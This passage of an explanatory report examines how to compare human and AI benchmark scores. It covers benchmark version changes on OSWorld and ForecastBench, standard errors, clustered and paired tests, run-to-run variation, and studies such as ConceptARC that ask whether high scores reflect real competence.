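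People could gain less than GPT-4 from such corrections, or more if faults in the tasks had caused most of their failures. Since about 14% of the tasks were affected, a human score of 72% could become anything from 58% to 86%, if scores on the other tasks stayed the same. Using GPT-4 to link the versions gives one number instead of this range, but it assumes that the corrections affect human scores in the same way as GPT-4's.

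Equating requires a conversion to hold across populations, so a conversion estimated from models shouldn't be applied to human scores without evidence that it also holds for people. The human re-tests in the previous section showed that it often doesn't. Using the logit scale wouldn't have helped there. For ImageNetV2, it predicts a human score of 89.0%, which is further from the measured score than the estimate from adding points.

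Researchers who have the old human results for each task can check the assumption without recruiting new participants. If people and the model failed the faulty tasks at similar rates and for the same reasons, the change in the model's score is a reasonable rough estimate of the change in the human score. If people had already passed most of those tasks, the corrections could raise the human score only slightly.

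### How ForecastBench compares people and models on different questions

ForecastBench relies on linking more heavily than most benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it to compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. A new round of 500 yes-or-no questions appears every two weeks, but the superforecasters answered only one round, in July 2024. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger note in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was not tested on any of the questions the superforecasters answered.

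The benchmark uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If someone gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the score is $(0.8-1)^2=0.04$. Lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula that adjusts the score on question $i$ for difficulty:

$$\text{adjusted score}_i=\text{Brier score}_i-\gamma_i+\bar{\gamma}.$$

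Here $\gamma_i$ is the question's estimated difficulty and $\bar{\gamma}$ is the average difficulty. If the average is 0.08, a forecaster who scores 0.18 on a question of difficulty 0.20 gets an adjusted score of 0.06, and one who scores 0.03 on a question of difficulty 0.02 gets 0.09. The first forecaster did better after the adjustment.

Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices and inflation rates. For these, ForecastBench estimates the difficulty of each question and the skill of each forecaster together, using everyone's results. Models that answered several rounds connect forecasters who never answered the same question. Consider this invented example:

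| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.08 | Not tested |
| Model A | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Model B | Not tested | 0.13 |

Judging by model A's scores, round 2 was harder by 0.04, so model B would have scored about 0.09 in round 1, slightly worse than people. As in the WorkBench example, this calculation assumes that a change of questions affects people and models equally. If people would have found round 2 only 0.02 harder, they would have scored 0.10 there, and model B would trail them by 0.03 instead of 0.01.

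The connecting models must also stay equally good. A model's knowledge stops at the end of its training, so later events may be harder for it to predict even if they are no harder for anyone else. ForecastBench reduces this problem by leaving a model out of the difficulty estimates once more than a year has passed since its training ended.

The other half of the questions come from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. In the main results table, the difficulty of each of these questions is the Brier score of the market's forecast on the day forecasts were due. In *The Copier Line*, a forum analysis of the benchmark's code and data, Dominus (2026) found that 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had been resolved. On these, people scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, so people were better by 0.0173. An AI system can be compared with the market on other questions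 in the same way.

This comparison is fair only if a forecaster's advantage over the market doesn't depend on the question's difficulty, but Dominus found that it does. When a question's difficulty for the market rises by one unit, the average forecaster's Brier score rises by only about two-thirds of a unit, so forecasters who get more hard questions look better. The effect on the human score is small. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions would change their advantage from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

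The adjustment still clearly improves on raw scores. In simulations by the institute that Dominus cites, rankings based on adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores.

Since March 2026 the results table has shown a more readable index, in which 100 is perfect and higher is better:

$$\text{index}=100\left(1-\sqrt{\text{mean adjusted score}}\right).$$

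The average difficulty $\bar{\gamma}$ is part of the adjusted score, and it changes as more questions are resolved. Between April and August 2026 it rose by 37% for market questions, and the index fell even for forecasts that had not changed:

| Index on market questions | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Best AI system | 75.8 | 76.6 |

On the August table, the AI system built by Cassi AI leads the superforecasters by one point. Comparing its August score with the human score from April would instead put the superforecasters 3.7 points ahead. The 4.7-point difference arises because the human score changed between versions, although the superforecasters made their forecasts two years earlier. Scores from this table are therefore comparable only if they come from the same date.

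In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had already objected in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the comparison is extrapolated. It also objected that people had faced many questions under severe time pressure and hadn't worked in teams, while AI developers now know the format and sources of the data questions in advance. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but these differences in test conditions are real, and adjusting for question difficulty does not remove them. The institute warns that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

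## Whether the gap is larger than its uncertainty

Even when people and a model have taken the same benchmark version, one can score higher by chance. The scores would have been slightly different with other tasks, other participants or another run of the model. A lead is weak evidence of a real difference unless it is clearly larger than the differences chance tends to produce.

### Sampling error in a pass rate

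Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary set of similar tasks. The benchmark score is then an estimate of the score on the larger set, and the standard error is the typical size of the estimate's miss. For a pass rate $p$ on $n$ tasks,

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}} .$$

If a model passes 50 of 100 tasks, its score has a standard error of five percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from about 40% to 60%. If researchers repeated the whole evaluation many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true pass rate. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

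The same formula applies to people. The standard error of the gap between two independent scores combines both:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{model}}^2+\text{SE}_{\text{people}}^2} .$$

### The OSWorld leads

The students' 72.36% on the original OSWorld corresponds to 267 passes in 369 tasks. The table compares this score with those of two later models on OSWorld-Verified. For now, the comparison assumes that the revision would not have changed the human score.

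| | Score | Standard error | 95% interval | Lead over students | 95% interval of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 72.36% | 2.3 | 67.8 to 76.9 | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 2.3 | 70.6 to 79.4 | 2.6 | −3.7 to +9.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 1.8 | 82.5 to 89.5 | 13.6 | +7.9 to +19.4 |

GPT-5.4's lead is 0.8 standard errors. If the model and the students were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 40% of the time. The results are compatible with anything from a small lead for the students to a clear lead for the model. Claude Fable 5's lead is 4.6 standard errors, which is far too large to attribute to the choice of tasks.

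The 86.0% comes from a single run in the official results that Yutori reproduces. R&D World (2026) gives Anthropic's own score as 85.0%, which Agentpedia describes as an average over five runs. With the lower score, the lead is 12.6 points, which is still more than four standard errors.

Developers sometimes ignore the sampling error in the human score, which makes small leads look more certain than they are. If the students' score were exact, a model at 77% would be 2.1 standard errors above it, enough for most researchers to call the lead statistically significant. The lead is only 1.5 standard errors once the students' sampling error is included.

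The calculation makes several simplifications. It assumes that OpenAI ran all 369 tasks; if OpenAI ran the permitted 361, GPT-5.4's standard error is about 0.03 points higher. It uses a pass-or-fail formula although the models' scores include partial credit, and Miller notes that this formula tends to overstate the uncertainty of such scores. It also treats the two scores as independent, although people and models attempted largely the same tasks. The most serious simplification is treating the students' 369 results as independent pieces of evidence.

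### Many tasks from a few people

If one careless student does 70 tasks, the carelessness affects all 70 results. Statisticians call such related results a cluster. Miller discusses clusters of questions, such as several about one passage of text. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for clusters raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

The same correction works when the clusters are people. If each person does $m$ tasks, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two results from the same person, the formula reduces to

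$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\text{SE}\,\sqrt{1+(m-1)\,\rho} .$$

The browser study by Yin and colleagues gives a rough estimate of $\rho$. Its four participants each attempted 35 tasks and passed between 60.0% and 88.6% of them at the first attempt. The simple formula, applied to all 140 results, gives a standard error of 3.6 points. Treating the four people's scores as four observations gives 6.2 points, so the 140 results carry about as much information as 47 independent ones, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.06.

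The next table shows how much the unstated number of OSWorld students could matter if $\rho$ were also 0.06 for them.

| Students | Tasks each | Standard error of the human score | Claude Fable 5's lead, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 369 | 1 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 37 | 10 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 37 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 74 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

With only five students, a lead of 13.6 points is much less secure than it first appeared. The usual multiplier of 1.96 is also too small, because five scores give a poor estimate of how much people vary. The correlation of 0.06 is uncertain, since it comes from four people who did different tasks, but even a low correlation matters when each person does dozens of tasks.

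Model evaluations often understate uncertainty too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2026 study by Messing, which found that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. A standard error that is 50% too small has to be doubled to correct it.

### Comparing results task by task

Some tasks are hard for both people and models, so a sample that happens to include many of them lowers both scores. A paired comparison removes this shared effect by using the difference between the two scores on each task. Miller recommends it whenever two models have answered the same questions, and it works equally well for a model and a person.

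With pass-or-fail results, only the tasks on which the two differ matter. Let $b$ be the number that the model passes and the person fails, and $c$ the number that the person passes and the model fails. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, use McNemar's test to compare agents in this way:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} .$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. GPT-5.4's 75.0% is worth about 277 passes, ten more than the students had, so $b-c$ is 10. The result then depends on how many tasks they differed on:

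| Tasks with different results | Only the model passed | Only the student passed | $\chi^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 18 | 8 | 3.85 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 2.00 |
| 116 | 63 | 53 | 0.86 |

The lead would be significant only if GPT-5.4 and the students had different results on 26 tasks or fewer, 7% of the benchmark. That is very unlikely. In the study by Yin and colleagues, two people who did the same task had different results 31% of the time, which would be about 116 OSWorld tasks. Even two runs of the same model can differ on more than 7% of tasks. *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of how agents handle buttons, sliders and other controls, ran GPT-5 mini twice on 278 tasks. The model scored 52.5% both times, but the result changed on 17.3% of the tasks.

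So pairing would probably not reduce the uncertainty enough to confirm GPT-5.4's lead, though it could for a somewhat larger lead. Pairing requires the people's and the model's results on each task, not just their totals, so *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, works from a table of individual results. After a benchmark revision, researchers can pair only the tasks that stayed the same.

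### Repeated runs and the best of several

A model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For a single agent with unchanged settings, the best and worst runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points.

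Setting the models to choose the most probable next word every time did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs with this setting, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then the model searched for a particular piece of code in one run and looked more broadly at the source files in the other. The first run failed because the model put its repair in the wrong place, and the second succeeded.

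OSWorld scores vary by similar amounts. Agent S3 with GPT-5 had a standard deviation of 1.5 points over its ten runs. Most entries in the official results show a deviation of 0.0 because they come from a single run. Newer models' scores may vary less. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 OSWorld tasks five times each. It passed 42 every time, failed six every time, and had mixed results on only two.

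Readers shouldn't add this variation to the standard errors calculated above, which already include it. A single run's score reflects both luck in the choice of tasks and luck in the model's attempts, and Miller's framework separates the two:

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{\text{variance between tasks}+\text{variance between attempts}/K}{n},$$

where $K$ is the number of attempts at each task. More attempts shrink only the second part. If GPT-5.4 varied as much as Agent S3, an unlimited number of runs would lower its standard error from 2.3 points to about 1.7. The interval for its lead would still run from roughly −3 to +8, assuming its average stayed at 75.0%, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the human score.

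Repeating a test on the same tasks can therefore make a score seem more precise than it is. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted each of 128 tasks eight times. It never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so its total hardly changed between sessions. The paper estimates that repeat scores on the same tasks have a standard deviation of 1.0 point. A score on 128 new tasks could differ by much more.

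Repeated runs are most useful for comparing two agents on the same tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, an evaluator needs about nine runs of each agent to detect a two-point improvement four times out of five, and 36 to detect a one-point improvement. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends combining paired comparisons with averaging, which can reveal differences several times smaller than comparing single runs can.

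Choosing the best run has the opposite effect, because it turns random variation into an apparent gain. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs averages about 2.3 points above the agent's typical score. That is nearly as large as GPT-5.4's lead over the students, although nothing suggests that OpenAI chose its score this way.

Picking the best attempt at each task raises the score much more. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that Agent S3 with GPT-5 solved about 78% of OSWorld tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% every time. Its average for a single run was 62.6%. The agent is ahead of the students when its best of ten attempts counts, but about ten points behind on the single-run average, which is the only one of these measures that matches how the students seem to have been tested.

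### How large a version effect would cancel the lead

Adding tasks reduces the sampling error in a comparison between versions, but it doesn't correct for the revision's effect on human scores. Suppose OSWorld had 36,900 tasks instead of 369 and both scores stayed the same. The interval for GPT-5.4's lead would narrow to between 2.0 and 3.3 points, which looks conclusive. But if the revision would have raised the human score by five points, the model would be more than two points behind.

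When nobody has measured the version effect, readers can at least calculate how large it would have to be to cancel the lead. The number of extra human passes needed is

$$k=n\,(M_{\text{new}}-H_{\text{old}}) .$$

GPT-5.4's lead would disappear if the revision had turned about 10 of the students' 102 failures into passes, and Claude Fable 5's would disappear at about 50.

These are net figures, because a revision can also turn passes into failures. For example, a student who passed in 2024 by reporting that the VS Code customisation was impossible would fail that task now that XLANG Lab counts it as feasible. If the repairs turned 16 failures into passes and six passes into failures, the net gain would be ten.

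Experiments with models suggest that a net gain of ten is quite possible. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions of 361 OSWorld tasks to spell out what the scorers check, then ran three models on both wordings. Some of the original instructions were ambiguous or didn't match the scorer, so people would lose marks on those tasks too. "Make Times New Roman the default Font" could apply to the open document or to every future one, and the scorer accepted only the second reading. Another task asked for five addresses, but its scorer accepted only answers with exactly three items.

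The next table shows, for several results, the share of failures that became passes or that the scorer had wrongly counted as failures. It also shows how many of the students' 102 failures each share would equal.

| Result | Share of failures | Equivalent for the students |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (70.2% to 73.1%) | 10% | 10 passes |
| Clearer instructions, Kimi K2.5 (50.8% to 55.5%) | 10% | 10 passes |
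| WorkBench corrections, GPT-4 (49% to 57%) | 16% | 16 passes |
| Wrong verdicts and broken tasks in the audit of 57 failed OSWorld runs | 18% | 18 passes |
| Clearer instructions, GPT-5 (57.6% to 68.1%) | 25% | 25 passes |
| *Needed to cancel GPT-5.4's lead* | *10%* | *10 passes* |
| *Needed to cancel Claude Fable 5's lead* | *49%* | *50 passes* |

Any one of these shifts would bring the students about level with GPT-5.4, but none would come close to cancelling Claude Fable 5's lead. The evidence is indirect because it comes from models. The rewritten instructions also differ from those in OSWorld-Verified, and they probably help more than ordinary repairs would because the researchers could see the scorers' code when they wrote them.

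A full check considers the version effect and sampling error together. If the students' results were independent, a net gain of about 30 passes for them would make Claude Fable 5's lead statistically insignificant, well before the lead reached zero. If only ten students took part and they differed as much as the people in the browser study, a net gain of about 20 would be enough, which is less than the 25 passes implied by GPT-5's improvement. Claude Fable 5 is very probably ahead of the students, but our confidence depends partly on how many students there were.

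## What a score above the human one shows about competence

If a model outscores a group of people on the same benchmark version under comparable conditions, and its lead is too large to attribute to chance, then it is better than those people at those tasks. Announcements often go further and say that the model reasons or understands better than people do. That is a claim about competence, and a high score is only indirect evidence for it.

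### Failing with the ability and passing without it

Cognitive scientists separate competence from performance because people and animals often know more than their behaviour shows. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but knows the right form, whereas an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin doesn't know the language.

Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) asks researchers to compare people and machines as carefully as psychologists compare adults with infants or chimpanzees, and it gives an example of each. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists showed them puppet shows, which required no hand control, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, so they did expect things to fall.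 Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers removed that obstacle by teaching one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which strengthened the case that he lacked the ability to learn it.

Firestone describes three ways to remove such obstacles from tests of people and machines, each with an example from image recognition. One is to give the machine a human limitation. Tiny changes to a photograph of a cat can make a neural network call it a dog, although people see no difference. One team put a model of the human retina in front of its networks and looked for changes that still fooled the networks. Those changes also fooled people who saw the pictures only briefly.

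Researchers can also test people under a machine's limitation. Some networks label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, but they must choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from the same kind of list, they agreed with the networks more often than they would have by chance.

A fair comparison of people and networks sometimes needs different test material for each. People recognise an object in a small piece of a picture until the piece shrinks below a certain size, and then their accuracy collapses. A network's accuracy collapsed just as suddenly when researchers chose the pieces using the network's own responses. When they had used people's responses to choose the pieces, networks seemed to decline gradually, which looked like a basic difference from human vision.

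Some differences remain despite all this. In a 2018 study, a common type of neural network could barely learn to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. Firestone treats this as a real gap in those networks, because the images were simple and people and networks chose between the same two answers.

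Firestone mostly defends machines that fail. When a model scores above people, the worry is that it used a shortcut, a pattern that produces right answers on the test without the ability the test is meant to measure. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets two conditions for a high score to indicate broader ability: the model must not have trained on the benchmark's data, and it must have learned the concepts the benchmark is about. For example, a model that passes an OSWorld task with a script may have little skill with a mouse.

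### The ConceptARC study

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts by asking models to explain their answers. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 but simpler. Each puzzle tests one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom".

The models were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. They received each grid as rows of digits that stood for colours in the text condition, and as a picture in the image condition. They had one attempt at each puzzle and had to give the finished grid and the rule in ordinary language. The human results come from an earlier study in which online participants saw the puzzles as pictures and got 73% right on their first attempts.

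The researchers then compared every rule with the one the puzzle's designers intended. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. One person and Claude both wrote exactly that. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number representing their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits the examples only by coincidence, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude instead chose the second-smallest of the least common digits and happened to be right.

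The next table gives the results for models that could also run Python code. The shares of intended rules in the text condition are derived from the study's detailed figures.

| | Text: right answer | Text: intended rule | Images: right answer | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
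| People | Not tested | Not tested | 73.0% | At least 54% |

With text, o3 scored slightly above people, and its score without Python was slightly higher, at 77.1%. But it stated the intended rule for only 57% of the puzzles. With images, it stated the intended rule more often than it gave the right answer. Its accuracy was 46 points lower with images than with text, while its share of intended rules was only 17 points lower. With text, Claude stated the intended rule as often as o3, although it gave far fewer right answers.

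Many of the failures with images came from misreading the image. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, and Beger and colleagues found visual errors in half to three-quarters of the responses they checked, depending on the model. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) similarly objects that ARC puzzles in general may be unfair to language models, because the puzzles don't use language and a five-year-old has a 500-million-year evolutionary head start in vision.

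The main evidence that o3's text score flatters it comes from the rules behind right answers:

| | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits the examples | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

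Beger and colleagues emphasise that about 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. However, they couldn't classify the rules for almost a fifth of people's right answers. If those rules resemble the rest, 91% of people's right answers came with the intended rule. If none of them was the intended rule, the figure is 74%, about the same as o3's. People probably use the intended ideas more often than o3, but how much more often is uncertain.

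o3 scores almost three points higher than people when all right answers count. If only right answers that used the intended rule counted, o3 would score 55% and people about 67%, assuming people's unclassified rules resemble the classified ones.

A model could solve a puzzle one way and describe its solution another way, although the stated rules are a reasonable guide because they matched the models' own answers in more than 90% of cases. The rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran the models three times on 48 puzzles, they classified a model's rule the same way all three times in only about 55% of cases. People never saw the digits, so they couldn't exploit them. Someone who solved the puzzles as rows of numbers might take some of the same shortcuts.

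A follow-up test replaced the digits with symbols such as "&" and "@", which leaves the puzzle unchanged. The accuracy of a newer model, GPT-5.2, fell from about 79% to 65% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and from 23% to 15% on those of ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues suspect that the model had adapted to the digits during training. Firestone's argument suggests that unfamiliar symbols may instead be harder for a model to read. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the prompt's format and the way a model splits text into tokens among the things that can hide an ability. The 65% is still well above the 48% that online workers averaged on their first try at the same ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

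### Results from newer models

Two studies from autumn 2026 extend this work. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, could use the rule of each ARC-AGI-1 training puzzle in five ways besides solving it. The models had to write a program for the rule, judge whether new examples followed it, make up an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The three named models solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way. Each of the five models passed all five extra tests on between 21% and 58% of the puzzles, and on between 1% and 8% of 50 newly written ones.

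These drops may partly reflect how hard it is to pass five tests in a row. A solver with an independent 90% chance on each would pass all five only 59% of the time. Nobody gave the five tests to people. For the new puzzles, two or three team members attempted the usual version, and the team kept a puzzle if at least one of them solved it. Many people who can solve a grid puzzle can't write a Python program for it. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do "anthropofabulation", and this comparison is open to that objection.

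Beger, Yi and Mitchell found that when a model had written a correct program for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle but got another test of the same rule wrong, its answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time. The model was therefore not following a mistaken rule consistently. They take this as a sign of hollow understanding, but it could equally be a slip by a model that knows the rule and applies it unreliably. One of their checks somewhat supports this second reading. On 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had already passed every kind of test, five tests of different kinds exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, and five tests of the same kind did so in 20.2%. Most of the failures would therefore have appeared without any change in the kind of test.

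Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids, for the same 16 concepts. They tested only models that anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

The model completed all ten grids in 23% of puzzles. That is low for a solver that has understood the rules, but far above the roughly 1% expected if each grid had an independent 63% chance of being solved. The model seems to apply some rules reliably and many others only partly.

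The models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new puzzles. They may have seen the old puzzles in training, since these have been public since 2023, or the new ones may be harder. Mondorf and colleagues checked that each rule was consistent and that the examples were enough to infer it, but they report no human scores, so either explanation is possible.

They also found that puzzles requiring the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced similar activity inside the models even when the puzzles looked quite different. In Qwen3.5-27B, two puzzles with the same operation produced more similar activity than two with different operations 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Matching the puzzles for visual similarity lowered this only to 72%. The models therefore seem to form some general representations of what a puzzle requires, though nobody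 has yet shown that they use these representations to find the answer.

### Whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

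| What the benchmark paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Only about a third of the papers gave a human score, and few indicated how much of a difference between models could be due to chance. Almost half of the definitions were for abilities whose meaning researchers dispute, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are somewhat approximate, because most papers were coded by only one reviewer, and reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 coded by two. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, including some of the most cited today.

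Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to show how people can use a good test to support an unsound claim. They consider it a generally valid measure of school mathematics. A high score is harder to interpret as evidence of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

### Whether repaired benchmarks predict more

If a benchmark measures a real ability, models that do well on it should also do well on other tasks that need that ability. A repaired benchmark should presumably predict those results better than the faulty original. In August 2026, Gevers and Daelemans tested this in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* with 23 models on four common-sense benchmarks and a revised version of each. They compared the scores with results on eight other tasks, such as working out what someone falsely believes or whether a story is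 physically possible.

The revised benchmarks did not predict the models' other results better than the originals did. Three of the four ranked the models in much the same order as the originals. The fourth, a paraphrased version of WinoGrande, changed the order and predicted results on one task less well. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.35 with scores on the false-belief task, compared with 0.88 for the original.

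The originals were not very good predictors either. The three best models on a commonsense benchmark and the three best on another task typically shared about one model. After Gevers and Daelemans controlled for each model's size, family and results on unrelated tests, no correlation remained statistically significant. In a separate analysis, though, commonsense scores helped predict how models from unfamiliar families would do on some of the tasks. Predictions improved most for false beliefs and physically possible stories, and less for a third task. For three others, they improved on only one of two scoring measures.

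The study gives reason to doubt that cleaner questions make a test more meaningful, but it has limited power. Some of the eight tasks had only 31 to 64 examples, and the models were fairly small, downloadable, and from older families. The study also doesn't rule out that revisions affect comparisons with people. If a repair raises every model's score by five points and the human score by eight, the models' ranking stays the same, but some models may fall below the human score.

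### Narrow tests or real ability

Sceptics argue that models outscore people mostly because the tests are flawed or narrow. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes scores as a mixture of questions memorised during training, genuine generalisation to similar ones, and reliance on surface patterns. Declerck and colleagues found faulty answer keys and uneven human tests in language benchmarks, which fits this view.

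A high score can also mislead on a flawless exam that no model has seen. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that a short exam works for people because people misunderstand in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and also write bad haiku, so an examiner can learn a lot from a few questions. If models misunderstand in other ways, they can answer those questions correctly and still fail at tasks that any person who gave the same answers could do.

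Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models about 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed about 40% of the time at producing or editing an example of it, and got a little over a quarter of yes-or-no questions wrong about whether an example fitted the concept. The researchers assume that a person who can define a concept can also use it. That is plausible for haiku but less so for game theory, where students often recite a definition and then misapply it. The models tested, which include GPT-4o, are also several generations old.

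The opposing argument relies on the whole record of results and not on any single test. A shortcut that works on one benchmark is unlikely to work on another with different tasks, makers and scoring. Suppose that a model without the ability has a 30% chance of beating people on any one test through some flaw in it. If the flaws are independent, its chance of beating people on five tests is

$$0.3^5 \approx 0.2\% .$$

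If the tests share a flaw, such as answers that are all available online, the chance could be close to 30%. The argument therefore depends on how different the tests are. Current models score higher than people on very different tests, including science questions in GPQA Diamond, desktop tasks in OSWorld-Verified and unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, though the exact size of each lead is uncertain.

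Supporters of this view also point to results outside benchmarks, and two of the studies in this section include some. Mondorf and colleagues used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to help write the programming language that generates their puzzles. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o mini screen 2,189 articles and discard more than 1,600 before the experts began. People checked at least some of the work in both cases, so the examples show what models can do under supervision. They still provide evidence that a benchmark can't, because researchers relied on the results.

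For this kind of work, it hardly matters whether the model thinks like a person. A program that passes thorough tests is useful, and a proof that a proof checker accepts is correct, however the model produced them. Beger and colleagues accept that unhumanlike reasoning can be an advantage, for instance in finding patterns in protein sequences. They are concerned about models that have to generalise as people do and explain themselves to people.

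The sceptics are right that a single score above the human score is weak evidence of a broad ability. Their evidence is strongest against claims that models reason the way people do. It is much weaker against the claim that current models are highly capable, because much of it comes from older or smaller models and from tests that people never took. A model can have a real ability even if it reaches its answers differently from people and makes mistakes that no person would make.

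### Evidence that could settle the question

Further tests of the same kind as before won't resolve this disagreement, but some other results would favour one side.

| Test | Result that suggests a shortcut | Result that suggests the ability |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks written after the model's training | The model's score falls and people's does not | Both stay about the same |
| Old tasks with an irrelevant detail changed | The model fails tasks it used to pass | The change makes no difference |
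| Related work outside the benchmark | High scorers do no better at it than low scorers | High scorers do better, even among models of similar size |
| Repeated questions about one idea | The answers contradict each other far more often than people's do | Mistakes are rare, or follow from one consistent misunderstanding |

People need to take part in all of these except the third. The ImageNet study is a good model for the first, because the same people labelled both the old and the new photographs. The human test also has to be fair in the ways Firestone describes, and people must not get the kind of extra training they had in Lampinen's example of nested sentences.

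Comparing mistakes can show whether a model and a person solve tasks in similar ways. Two solvers who each get 80% of the tasks right will agree, both right or both wrong, on 68% of them by chance. A common measure of shared mistakes is

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}} .$$

If a person and a model agree on 84% of the tasks, $\kappa$ is 0.5, halfway between chance and complete agreement. If two people typically reach 0.5 with each other and a model reaches only 0.1 with either of them, the tasks that are hard for the model are probably different from the ones that are hard for people. The model's right answers are still right, but an exam designed around human mistakes could miss the model's mistakes, so a developer should test the model on the actual work before relying on its score.
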